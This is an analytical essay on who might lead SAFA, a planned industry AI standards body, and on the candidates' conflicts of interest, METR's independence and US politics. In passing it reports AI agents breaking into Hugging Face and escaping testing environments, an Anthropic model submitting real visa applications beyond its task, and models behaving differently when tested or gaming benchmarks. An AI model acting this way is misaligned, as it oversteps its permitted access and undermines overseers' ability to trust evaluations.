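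Stepping away from a fund with one general partner is harder than selling shares to resolve a conflict of interest, because the fund's investors are paying for his judgment in particular. They would usually also expect him to work on it more or less full time. The chief executive of a new standards body with no staff and no settled rules would have to work full time too, and the fund was to begin investing by the end of 2026, just when SAFA hoped to launch. It is very unlikely that one person could do both jobs properly.

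Krishnan could find the time to serve as chair instead, since many chairs work part time. But he would then keep the fund while presiding over the board that is supposed to supervise the chief executive, so his conflict of interest would be permanent.

The fund makes it less likely that Krishnan would become chief executive, but it shows less about what happened in September. Three people said that he had considered starting his own fund even before he joined the administration, so the plan was probably not a response to a rejection by SAFA. His other plans had also been unsettled. In June The Next Web reported that he was starting an institution focused on AI policy and would keep advising the White House from outside. In July he told the podcast that he would be "mysterious and vague" about his next job. The institution may have turned into the fund, or he may have been planning both.

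The fund was also still at an early stage in October, with no date for a first close, the point at which the first investors formally commit their money. Until then he could have dropped it with little harm to anyone but himself. His fundraising therefore doesn't show whether he wanted to run SAFA, because someone who did might sensibly have kept raising money in case the offer never came. Once the fund has taken investors' money, it would be much harder for him to leave it for SAFA.

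## Arati Prabhakar's record and what she would bring

Arati Prabhakar has been a venture capitalist too, but she has spent more of her career in government, where she ran two large agencies and a White House office. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is CAISI's parent. On paper this makes her a better fit than Krishnan. How much her experience would matter depends on the post, which is still unknown.

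### Two agencies and fifteen years in Silicon Valley

Prabhakar was born in India and grew up mostly in Lubbock, Texas. She was the first woman to earn a doctorate in applied physics at Caltech, according to Michel's *Arati Prabhakar* (2025). After a fellowship in Congress, she spent seven years at DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research. In 1993, at 34, she became director of NIST. The Senate confirmed her unanimously, according to the White House's *President Biden to Nominate Dr. Arati Prabhakar to Lead Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2022).

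She left NIST in 1997. Between heading NIST and heading DARPA, she spent 15 years in Silicon Valley, according to her official White House biography, *Director's Office*. She was chief technology officer of Raychem, a materials manufacturer, then president of Interval Research, a private laboratory, and from 2001 to 2011 she invested in startups at U.S. Venture Partners. She ran DARPA from 2012 to 2017 and founded a nonprofit, Actuate, in 2019. In October 2022 she became Biden's science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and she stayed until he left office on 20 January 2025.

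DARPA does not set standards. While Prabhakar was director, it spent about $3 billion a year, mostly on outside researchers attempting things that might well fail, so her main job was deciding what to fund and when to stop. But some of the agency's work under her resembles SAFA's. In 2016, it held a contest in Las Vegas in which seven computer systems found and patched software flaws without human help. Anyone who tests a frontier model for hacking ability has to solve some of the same problems as the contest's organizers, such as finding targets the model has not seen before.

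### What NIST does

NIST is a measurement laboratory and mostly does not regulate. Its staff keep official time, publish encryption standards and sell samples of known composition, including peanut butter, so that other laboratories can check their instruments. If two laboratories disagree about the fat in a food, a NIST sample can show which is wrong. When two teams test the same frontier AI model for the same dangerous ability and get different results, they have no agreed way to tell whose test was better. SAFA would have to provide one. NIST also accredits testing laboratories, which is similar to SAFA's planned task of setting qualifications for auditors.

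Private organisations write most technical standards in the United States. A 1996 law, passed while Prabhakar ran NIST, required federal agencies to use those standards where they could and gave NIST the job of coordinating them. So she knows how a standard written by industry can gain official standing without a new regulator, which is roughly what SAFA's founders hope for.

NIST's best-known failure of those years was a voluntary standard for encrypting telephone calls, published in February 1994. It was built around the "Clipper chip", which let the government recover the keys and listen in. The National Security Agency had designed the algorithm and kept it secret. Nearly all the public comments were hostile, few companies adopted the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years. The policy came from the White House, and it is unclear how much say Prabhakar had. But the episode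 shows that the head of a standards agency can end up publishing a standard that somebody else designed, as SAFA's head would if engineers at the three companies wrote the benchmarks.

Her experience at NIST is also about thirty years old and predates frontier models. NIST's main guidance on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, came out in January 2023 and is voluntary.

### The companies' commitments of July 2023

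In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These included testing the security of their models before release, sharing information about managing risks and investing in cybersecurity, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) notes that the companies also pledged to work with standards-setting bodies. Eight more companies signed in September.

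Prabhakar advised Biden on AI and defended the voluntary commitments in public, but it is not clear how much of the negotiating she did. When an Associated Press reporter asked which promises had been hardest to get, she did not name any. She said instead that "the realities of operating in the market" limit how far individual companies can go, and that the commitments were "only one part of it" (Fortune, *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks…*, 2023). The following month, in a statement to a House subcommittee, she called them "a bridge to regulation" (*Testimony of Arati Prabhakar*, 2023).

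Her point about the market is a good argument for a common standard, since a company can more easily be cautious if its rivals have to be equally cautious. It is a weaker argument for SAFA as planned, because the first round of evaluations would leave out Meta and many open-source developers.

The companies kept their promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each signatory's public conduct against a rubric, giving OpenAI 83% and Apple, a later signatory, 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with at least 60% each. This is mildly encouraging about SAFA's three founders, which all belong to the Forum. But the researchers could only score what was public, so a low score may mean that a company did little or disclosed little. They also blamed the design of the scheme, because the wording was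 often vague and nobody had set up a way to monitor what the companies did. The White House avoided some of these faults when it collected a separate set of commitments on image-based sexual abuse in 2024, while Prabhakar was still in office.

SAFA is meant to turn the laboratories' promises into concrete standards, so Prabhakar could have to repair a scheme she had promoted. She would know what the promises were supposed to mean, but she might be reluctant to conclude that some of them had little substance.

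### The executive order of October 2023

The second part of her White House record was Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, which had more legal force than the first part but didn't last as long. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about them and share their safety test results. It also required NIST to write guidelines for testing, and NIST soon housed the new AI Safety Institute, now CAISI.

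Many officials worked on the order. Karen Kornbluh, who directed the National AI Office, led the order's implementation, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*. But Prabhakar's own office had to write the rules for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. The rules, published in April 2024, required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders and customers.

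In her public record, this is the closest she has come to making companies do something they might not have done otherwise. It depended on federal research money, which SAFA will not have. But large customers could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to buy models that SAFA had not passed.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day Prabhakar left office. Public Knowledge's *Hopes and Fears for President Trump’s AI Action Plan* describes the repeal as one of his first acts. Three days later he told officials to prepare their own plan, as Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025) recounts. Krishnan helped write that plan. The reporting requirement ended with Biden's order, but the institute survived under a new name. In May 2025 Trump also told officials to revise or replace the DNA rules.

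The voluntary commitments had no legal force, so he had nothing to revoke. That favors a private body, since no president could abolish SAFA with a signature, but the companies could abandon it just as easily.

### What she has said since leaving office

Prabhakar became a fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, and in July 2025 filed a brief supporting the states that had sued over Trump's freezes on federal funding. Her main complaint about his AI policy concerned state laws. In late 2025 she told Fast Company that it makes no sense to block the states while opposing "every action at the federal level", according to Briefly's *'Huge red flag'*, a digest of the interview. Krishnan supported the executive order she was criticising.

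*America Needs Better AI Ambitions*, an essay of 11 December 2025 that Prabhakar wrote with her former chief of staff, Ramzanali, is her fullest statement on AI. Most of it is about what AI could do for drug development, tutoring and weather forecasting if the government paid for research, data and testing. On safety, they assign responsibility for regulation to the public sector, writing that "waiting for industry alone to solve these problems simply won't work."

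This is hard to reconcile with a body that three companies plan to set up without government oversight. She could still join in good conscience if she saw SAFA as another bridge to regulation, but the last effort she described that way did not lead to regulation. She might reasonably ask the founders to commit in writing to seeking legal backing by a certain date.

The essay and her earlier interviews also suggest how she would approach testing. She told the Associated Press that AI models are black boxes, but that medicines are too, in a way. She said she could not predict exactly how the pill she takes every day will act on her cells, yet clinical trials have made such drugs safe enough to use. She expected AI tests to be similarly imperfect but useful. A month earlier, Fortune (2023) quoted her comparing the ability to slow AI down to "having brakes on a car".

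Krishnan used the drug regulator as his example of what AI must never have, so he and Prabhakar differ sharply here, although she does not seem to have proposed licensing AI models like drugs. Her analogy is also less comforting than it sounds, because a model, unlike a drug, may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and testers have to allow for that.

She has said little about this problem. In her 2023 testimony, she sorted the risks of AI into four groups: false information and fraud, safety and security, civil rights and privacy, and jobs. The essay adds chatbots that encourage suicide. Her list includes cyberattacks and biological weapons but not models that deceive their developers. Hassabis wanted the standards body to test for signs of deception. Both documents date from before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and she may think differently now.

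In 2026 Prabhakar has been more visible as a defender of public research. According to Michel's profile, last updated in October, she is developing a project about the people behind major American innovations and pressing for public investment in AI for education and medicine. The profile does not mention SAFA, but such a profile would probably leave out a private conversation about a job.

### Her ties to industry

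The test for Krishnan was whether he would have a stake in any company whose value depends on what SAFA decides or what its staff know. Prabhakar's known investments are much older than his fund. Tech Policy Press' *Arati Prabhakar* says she backed startups in semiconductors and clean technology, and she left U.S. Venture Partners about fifteen years ago. One of the firm's investments was Solyndra, a solar company that failed in 2011 after receiving a large federal loan guarantee. Opponents could bring that up again, but the investment gives her no financial stake in AI today.

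Her current holdings are not public. While she was science adviser, ethics rules required her to disclose her investments and either sell any that conflicted with her work or stay out of decisions affecting them. She has been free to buy what she likes since January 2025. Shares in a chipmaker would fail the test even though SAFA would never judge a chipmaker, because a slowdown of the kind Hassabis described would reduce demand for chips. Advising one of the three founders for pay would be worse. There is no sign of either, and on the public evidence she has a much smaller conflict of interest than Krishnan. To settle the question, SAFA should ask for a list of her holdings and clients before appointing her.

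### An office or a name on the letterhead

Nothing public shows that Prabhakar would have real authority at SAFA, since 李 does not specify a post for her. Her involvement is therefore not clear evidence that the companies are serious about standards. It might be if she had that authority, because she has run a standards agency and could apply her judgment to the rules.

Suppose SAFA's testers find that a founder's unreleased model gives novices useful help with a biological weapon, and the founder says the test is flawed. To have authority in that dispute, Prabhakar would need to be able to fail the model or publish the result without asking anyone. If she could only send a memo to a board the founders had chosen, SAFA could use her name, but the founders would still make the decision.

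As director of DARPA, Prabhakar could start or cancel programs, but as Biden's science adviser she could only give advice, which he was free to ignore. Advisers can be very influential when the person they advise wants to hear the truth. At SAFA, that person might work for a company with a launch planned for the following week, and might not want to hear it.

Besides authority, Prabhakar would need testers who report to her, access to the models, and the ability to reopen any benchmarks the working group finished before she arrived. Otherwise, she would be enforcing the group's judgment, as NIST enforced another agency's with the Clipper chip.

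The less flattering interpretation is that the companies want a respected former official associated with SAFA but would rather not specify her authority. Their obvious motive would be to reassure people who distrust an industry body. But founders who wanted a strong SAFA would want her for much the same reason, so their interest in her is weak evidence of their intentions. Her lack of a job title isn't evidence of a plan to sideline her either, because Krishnan, Rice and Friedberg have none and the group may not have decided on titles.

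The terms of an appointment would be much better evidence. A contract for two days a month, with no staff and no right to see test results, would support the less flattering interpretation, whatever her title. A full-time post with the final say over benchmarks would count heavily against it. After the launch, comparing the drafts of the first standard with the published version could show whether her judgment had influenced the rules, for example if a stricter threshold she had asked for had survived a founder's objection.

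Even without authority, she would have the power to resign and explain why. The companies would have to take that threat seriously, because she is 67, has already run two agencies and does not need the job to make her reputation. But she could resign only once, and probably only after the decision she objected to had been made.

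## The chair, the scientific adviser and the other people named

Prabhakar's influence at SAFA, like everyone else's, would depend on her post. The companies have not published how SAFA would divide its powers among its chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, so the best guide is what people with these titles usually do elsewhere.

A chief executive runs the organisation from day to day, which includes hiring staff, spending the budget and deciding when to act against a member that has broken a rule. A chair leads the board, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive. A scientific adviser helps decide what the tests measure and what score counts as dangerous, but often has no staff and cannot make anyone follow the advice.

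If an OpenAI model scored just above SAFA's threshold for hacking ability and OpenAI disputed the result, the adviser would say whether the test was sound, and the chief executive would decide whether to record a failure. If OpenAI then complained to the board, the chair would have a large say in whether the directors backed the chief executive or began looking for a new one. The chair could therefore be the most important person in such a dispute, even with little to do for most of the year.

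### Condoleezza Rice and David Friedberg

Rice was provost of Stanford University before she became George W. Bush's national security adviser and then his secretary of state. In 2020 she became director of the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford. None of these jobs involved testing AI, so she would probably suit the chair's job better than the chief executive's.

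Rice has dealt with secrets and allied governments for much of her career, as few AI researchers have, and that experience is relevant to the job. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with early access to every laboratory's models would soon produce findings that are themselves national security assets, and would become a prime target for spies. They also expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that industry pays for. It is less certain how much Rice's name would help in Europe, where many people still associate her with the Iraq war.

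In 2009 she also joined the board of C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. SAFA would be unlikely to judge C3.ai itself, but the company builds products on other developers' models, so she should give up any remaining stake before taking a post.

Friedberg worked at Google in the mid-2000s and then founded the Climate Corporation, which used weather data to price insurance for farmers. Monsanto bought it in 2013 for about $1 billion. He has since started and invested in companies, many in agriculture and biology, and he co-hosts the *All-In* podcast with David Sacks. Pricing insurance against rare, costly events is somewhat like SAFA's work, since a standards body also has to decide how much caution a small chance of disaster justifies. But he is an active investor, like Krishnan, and SAFA would need to see what he owns.

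### Beth Barnes and METR

Barnes, one of the two people 李 names for scientific adviser, presents a harder problem because her organisation already does much of what SAFA is supposed to regulate. She worked at OpenAI before founding the group that became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It started inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit Christiano had founded, and became independent in December 2023. METR measures what AI agents can do on a computer. More recently it has also studied whether agents might do things that no human intended, and whether anyone would catch them.

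METR has worked with all three of SAFA's founders. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's staff access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In separate exercises this year, its staff spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's systems for monitoring AI agents and three weeks attacking Anthropic's, and found new weaknesses in both.

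Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, three weeks after Barnes's name became public, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require some redactions.

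METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that might help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, which is better than saying nothing, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

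METR would presumably want to qualify as an auditor under SAFA's rules. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. If SAFA required auditors to take no money from AI companies, METR would benefit and a commercial firm like Accenture might have to drop out. A rule that auditors must have several hundred employees would favor Accenture and exclude METR, which has about 35. There are honest arguments for both rules, and Barnes may sincerely believe in the first. But outsiders couldn't tell whether she had recommended it on its merits or because it suited METR, and she might not be sure herself.

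*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that people who might gain from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. That principle is aimed at developers, whereas an evaluator mostly has an incentive to favour more testing and the kinds of testing it already does. Even people who fear a lax SAFA, and so might welcome Barnes's conflict of interest, should worry about it, because a company that failed a METR audit could reply that METR's own head had helped decide what counts as a good audit.

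### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) makes the harshest attack on METR's independence in the polemic *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that it is not. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. Gyges adds that METR is far too small to monitor a company with thousands of employees, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

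METR relies mainly on donations, refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies, and has taken no funding from the companies themselves. But it does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. Gyges replies that tokens are what the laboratories sell, so a gift of tokens is worth money. This is right, although an evaluator has to run a model to test it, so accepting free tokens for that purpose is not in itself corrupt. The tokens that METR uses for its general research and engineering are harder to defend, because they save it money.

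METR's published work suggests that it isn't trying to please Anthropic. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Gyges is more convincing about Anthropic's power over METR than about METR's bias. If Barnes, as SAFA's adviser, backed a test that Anthropic's next model was likely to fail, Anthropic could reduce METR's access, and she would know that when she gave the advice.

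Confidentiality could also limit what Barnes can tell SAFA, however honest she is. In the pilot this spring, METR could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved. Barnes might learn through METR's work at one company that models can cheat on a test SAFA is about to adopt, and be unable to tell SAFA why she objects to it.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano has a strong technical record. He ran the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models, and did pioneering work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, where his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

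Christiano's conflict of interest is more direct than Barnes's. 李 places him on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the foundation received a large stake in the company and the right to appoint its directors. At SAFA, Christiano would help judge OpenAI and two of its main rivals while also helping to govern OpenAI. If he also kept advising CAISI, he would be on both sides of the talks about which body tests what.

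Choosing him over Barnes would not entirely remove the problem with auditors either, since METR grew out of an evaluation project that he launched.

His views on AI risk make him less likely to go easy on OpenAI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, links to a statement of his as an example of researchers and industry leaders who think the danger of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing down. But his views would not reassure Anthropic or Google if he recommended a test that OpenAI's models happened to pass and theirs did not.

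### Would stepping aside be enough?

Defenders of appointments like these usually say that very few people have the expertise, and that a person with a conflict of interest can step aside from the decisions it affects.

Expertise is scarce. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource of all, and says they are increasingly concentrated in private companies. But SAFA needs only one scientific adviser, or a few. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has nearly fifty authors, from universities and research institutes as well as evaluators. Some are lawyers or policy specialists, and others have their own conflicts of interest, but the list makes it hard to believe that only Barnes and Christiano could do the job.

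The adviser's conflicts could come up almost every week, because SAFA would begin with three founders and a few very general rules. Stepping aside would probably work less well than it does for judges, who can leave a case to a colleague if they own shares in the company and still hear hundreds of others. The table covers the main decisions SAFA has to make, assuming that both people keep their present roles.

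| Decision | Barnes's conflict | Christiano's conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Which models need evaluation | Moderate: a lower threshold means more work for evaluators | Direct: it decides which of OpenAI's models, and its rivals', SAFA covers |
| What the tests measure | Direct if METR's methods are among the options | Direct: OpenAI's models have to pass |
| What counts as an incident | Moderate: METR investigates incidents | Direct: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
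| Who may audit | Direct: METR would probably apply | Moderate: OpenAI needs auditors, and he helped start METR's work |
| How to share work with CAISI | Moderate: METR might do some of the testing | Direct: he advises CAISI |
| Whether one company's model failed | Direct if METR evaluated it | Direct for OpenAI, and its rivals would object too |

Barnes or Christiano could manage the moderate conflicts by disclosing them. Barnes could also leave the room when SAFA discussed a model that METR had evaluated. But if she recused herself from the auditor rules and from any test that resembled METR's, she couldn't do most of the work SAFA would want from a scientific adviser. Recusal would leave Christiano with even less to do.

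Doctors write medical guidelines, and American accountants oversaw their own auditing for decades, so one could object that professions have always let practitioners write the rules. But the accountants' case is not encouraging. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to supervise auditors of listed companies. The board has expertise without being controlled by current auditors, because the law requires exactly two of its five members to be certified public accountants and bars all members from taking a share of an accounting firm's profits while serving.

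Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI: a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. METR's president, Chris Painter, co-wrote the paper, though its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy go further. They would separate the people who write safety specifications from those who carry out evaluations, and fund each group from a different source. Barnes would do both jobs if she advised SAFA while running METR.

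The conflict would matter less if the science were settled, because outsiders could then check the adviser's work. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on a company's alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has taught it to game them. SAFA's adviser would therefore often have to rely on judgment, where a conflict of interest does the most harm and is hardest to detect.

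So Barnes should leave METR if she wants the post, and Christiano should leave the OpenAI Foundation's board and stop advising CAISI. Losing Barnes would hurt METR, but it would probably survive, since it has a president and Barnes already handed over its management once, in 2024, to become head of research. She would still feel loyal to her old colleagues, and a cooling-off period would reduce that loyalty only a little.

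If neither wants to give up so much, SAFA could consult them without making either its scientific adviser. It could ask several researchers with different ties for written advice, publish it, and leave the decision to someone else. Parliamentary committees hear from experts who have a stake in the outcome in much the same way. But whoever made the decision would need to know enough to tell good advice from bad.

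### Why researchers were named only for the advisory post

Krishnan, Prabhakar and Rice all served presidents, and the group seems to have discussed them for the top posts. Barnes and Christiano, who have spent years studying how AI could go badly wrong, come up only as possible advisers. A cynic would say the companies want famous people to reassure Washington, and want the people most likely to fail a model in advisory jobs, where they have no power to do so.

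But many public bodies separate management from science. When Christiano joined the AI Safety Institute in 2024, its director was Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic policy aide. In Britain, the investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the government's AI safety institute, while Geoffrey Irving, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist. Running an organisation takes different skills from designing a test, and many good researchers would hate doing it. The conflicts of interest are also a legitimate reason to keep Barnes and Christiano out of the final decision.

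The pattern among the candidates is loose. Prabhakar is a physicist, Friedberg made his name in business, and there may have been others whom nobody has named.

The ordinary explanation is therefore more likely to account for the split between managers and scientists, but it explains less well why the scientist would be an adviser. Christiano's job at the Institute was to design and conduct tests, and the Institute had a separate senior adviser, the political scientist Rob Reich, who worked with civil society groups. If SAFA offered Christiano a purely advisory post, he would have less authority over testing than he had at the Institute, a government office that could not compel companies to do anything.

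Whether this matters depends largely on the chief executive. Someone with Prabhakar's training could question a company's claim that a test was flawed. Rice would have to rely on others to explain the test, and if SAFA's scientific adviser had no testers, most of the people able to do that would work for the companies.

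## What the choice of leader says about party politics and access to government

Rice could hire people to explain a test to her, but SAFA would find it harder to gain goodwill in Washington by hiring staff. Krishnan worked for Trump and Prabhakar for Biden, so choosing either would look political. "Political" could refer here to access, meaning that officials take the leader's calls; to balance, meaning that both parties see someone they trust in a position to influence the result; or to alignment, meaning that the body adopts one party's policy as its own.

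An appointment can give SAFA one of these without the others. Rice is a Republican and might reassure many Republicans in Congress, but she might not be able to get anyone a meeting at the White House, because in 2016 she called on Trump to withdraw from the presidential race. An engineer unknown in Washington could align SAFA with the administration by copying the president's policy into SAFA's rulebook.

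Access doesn't guarantee friendly treatment, either. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the six companies that signed Trump's AI accord in September, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was present. According to Stan, Ferguson has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments.

### The argument from access

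Someone who favors Krishnan for his contacts might reason like this:

1. SAFA has no legal force, so it needs the government's goodwill.
2. As a former Trump adviser, Krishnan has that goodwill.
3. So he is a sensible choice to lead SAFA.

SAFA has needed goodwill more since September, because the White House has started doing some of the work SAFA planned to do. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force. He leads it with Ferguson, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. The force has no budget and answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

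The Force's first case involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

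The Force then told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it put Michael in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

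SAFA also plans to write rules for reporting incidents. A company that faced two sets of rules would probably give priority to Michael's, because he has threatened in an interview to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). The Force has no legal powers of its own, but its leaders can call on agencies that do.

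The overlap grew in December, when the six signatories agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

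SAFA was going to set the qualifications for auditors, but its founders will now probably hire their auditors before SAFA exists. If SAFA's rules later exclude one of those auditors, its leader will have to tell a founder, and in effect the White House, that the founder's first audit does not count.

The best argument for a leader with access to government is the Force's deadline. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Counted from the October meeting, that period ends on 12 February 2027, around the time SAFA hopes to launch. A leader with good contacts could ask officials to treat any company that meets SAFA's standards as cooperating. Michael's threat would then back SAFA's rules somewhat as the SEC backs FINRA's, although he could withdraw it whenever he liked.

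Krishnan probably has the contacts to ask for this. Kupor was managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz while Krishnan was a general partner there. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who attended the December meeting, also worked with Krishnan in the White House. But the founders already deal with the Force, and its chairman, Clayton, needs little explanation of self-regulation because he headed the SEC in Trump's first term. Krishnan would add personal trust, which is valuable but hard to measure from outside.

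### How quickly access can disappear

CAISI's recent directors had more formal standing than SAFA's leader would have, but that did not help them much. The administration replaced Collin Burns in April after less than a week because he had worked at Anthropic, according to 张 in *特朗普新任命的"AI沙皇"辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*.

His successor, Chris Fall, had served in Trump's first administration as head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Yet CAISI had no central role when its own department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June. In July the White House left CAISI off the list of agencies in a new program for coordinating information about software flaws.

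Fall resigned that month without giving a public reason, so we can't say that his lack of influence drove him out.

Krishnan's friends could reply, perhaps rightly, that Fall ran a small technical office and that Krishnan knows the people who make the decisions. But if the administration would not accept Burns, an official who used to work for Anthropic, it might at some point refuse to deal with a body that Anthropic helped to found, whoever ran it.

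White House policy has also moved since Krishnan ruled out an "FDA for AI". By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill that requires government approval of new models as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". That is the paper's assessment, not official policy. If it is right, someone who was aligned with the White House in June could be arguing against it by the time SAFA opens.

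### Congress after the midterms

The argument from access also treats the government as a single body. In November the Democrats won both the House and the Senate (St. George, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, 2026). They took at least 258 House seats (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). The new Congress meets in January, just as SAFA hopes to start work.

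Only Congress can give SAFA lasting legal backing. Members of Congress now have three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The last column of the table is an inference from how each proposal divides the work.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who tests models | Room for SAFA |
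|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Most: someone has to write standards for the verifiers to use |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Some: SAFA could help to qualify verifiers, but officials would decide on releases |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government-set safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Least: the government would take over SAFA's main functions |

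The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. SAFA's working group had doubted CAISI, which is understaffed, but this draft would make it the founders' regulator. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so SAFA might be useful in the meantime.

Krishnan would have a hard time with the sponsors. Only one of the five, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican, and at least two of the proposals would bring about much of what he told the Financial Times would never happen.

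But the Democrats cannot pass these laws alone. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House if everyone votes, 32 more than the Democrats' 258. In the Senate they had 53 seats, including two independents, when Newsroom America published *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) on election night. If that number held, they would need 14 Republicans to override a veto and seven to end a filibuster. A federal AI law before January 2029 therefore needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto, and someone who could persuade Trump to sign would be very useful.

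Party is also a poor guide to who wants regulation. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, jointly pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Krishnan's White House contacts would not necessarily help him with Hawley.

The argument is fairly strong if SAFA mainly wants recognition from the Super Intelligence Force this winter, but much weaker if the founders want a statute, because the people who would write one have little reason to trust Krishnan.

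### Would appointing both make SAFA bipartisan?

The obvious remedy is to appoint Prabhakar as well. If the companies did contact Krishnan about the chief executive post, as 金融界 reports, the most likely pairing would have him running SAFA and Prabhakar in an unspecified role.

That would give SAFA a familiar name from each administration, but balance also requires that both people can affect what SAFA does. Congress allows no more than three of the SEC's five commissioners to belong to the same party, and each has a vote. Prabhakar would need a similar power, such as a veto over new standards. A vote protects balance only while its holder keeps the seat. The FTC has a similar limit on party membership, but in March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, leaving only Republicans.

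A second weakness is that the two candidates represent administrations better than parties. Krishnan has enemies on the far right, and Republicans like Hawley want more regulation than he does. Prabhakar would reassure some Democrats, but the Democrats now sponsoring bills want the government to regulate AI, as she does, and might wonder why she had joined a private substitute.

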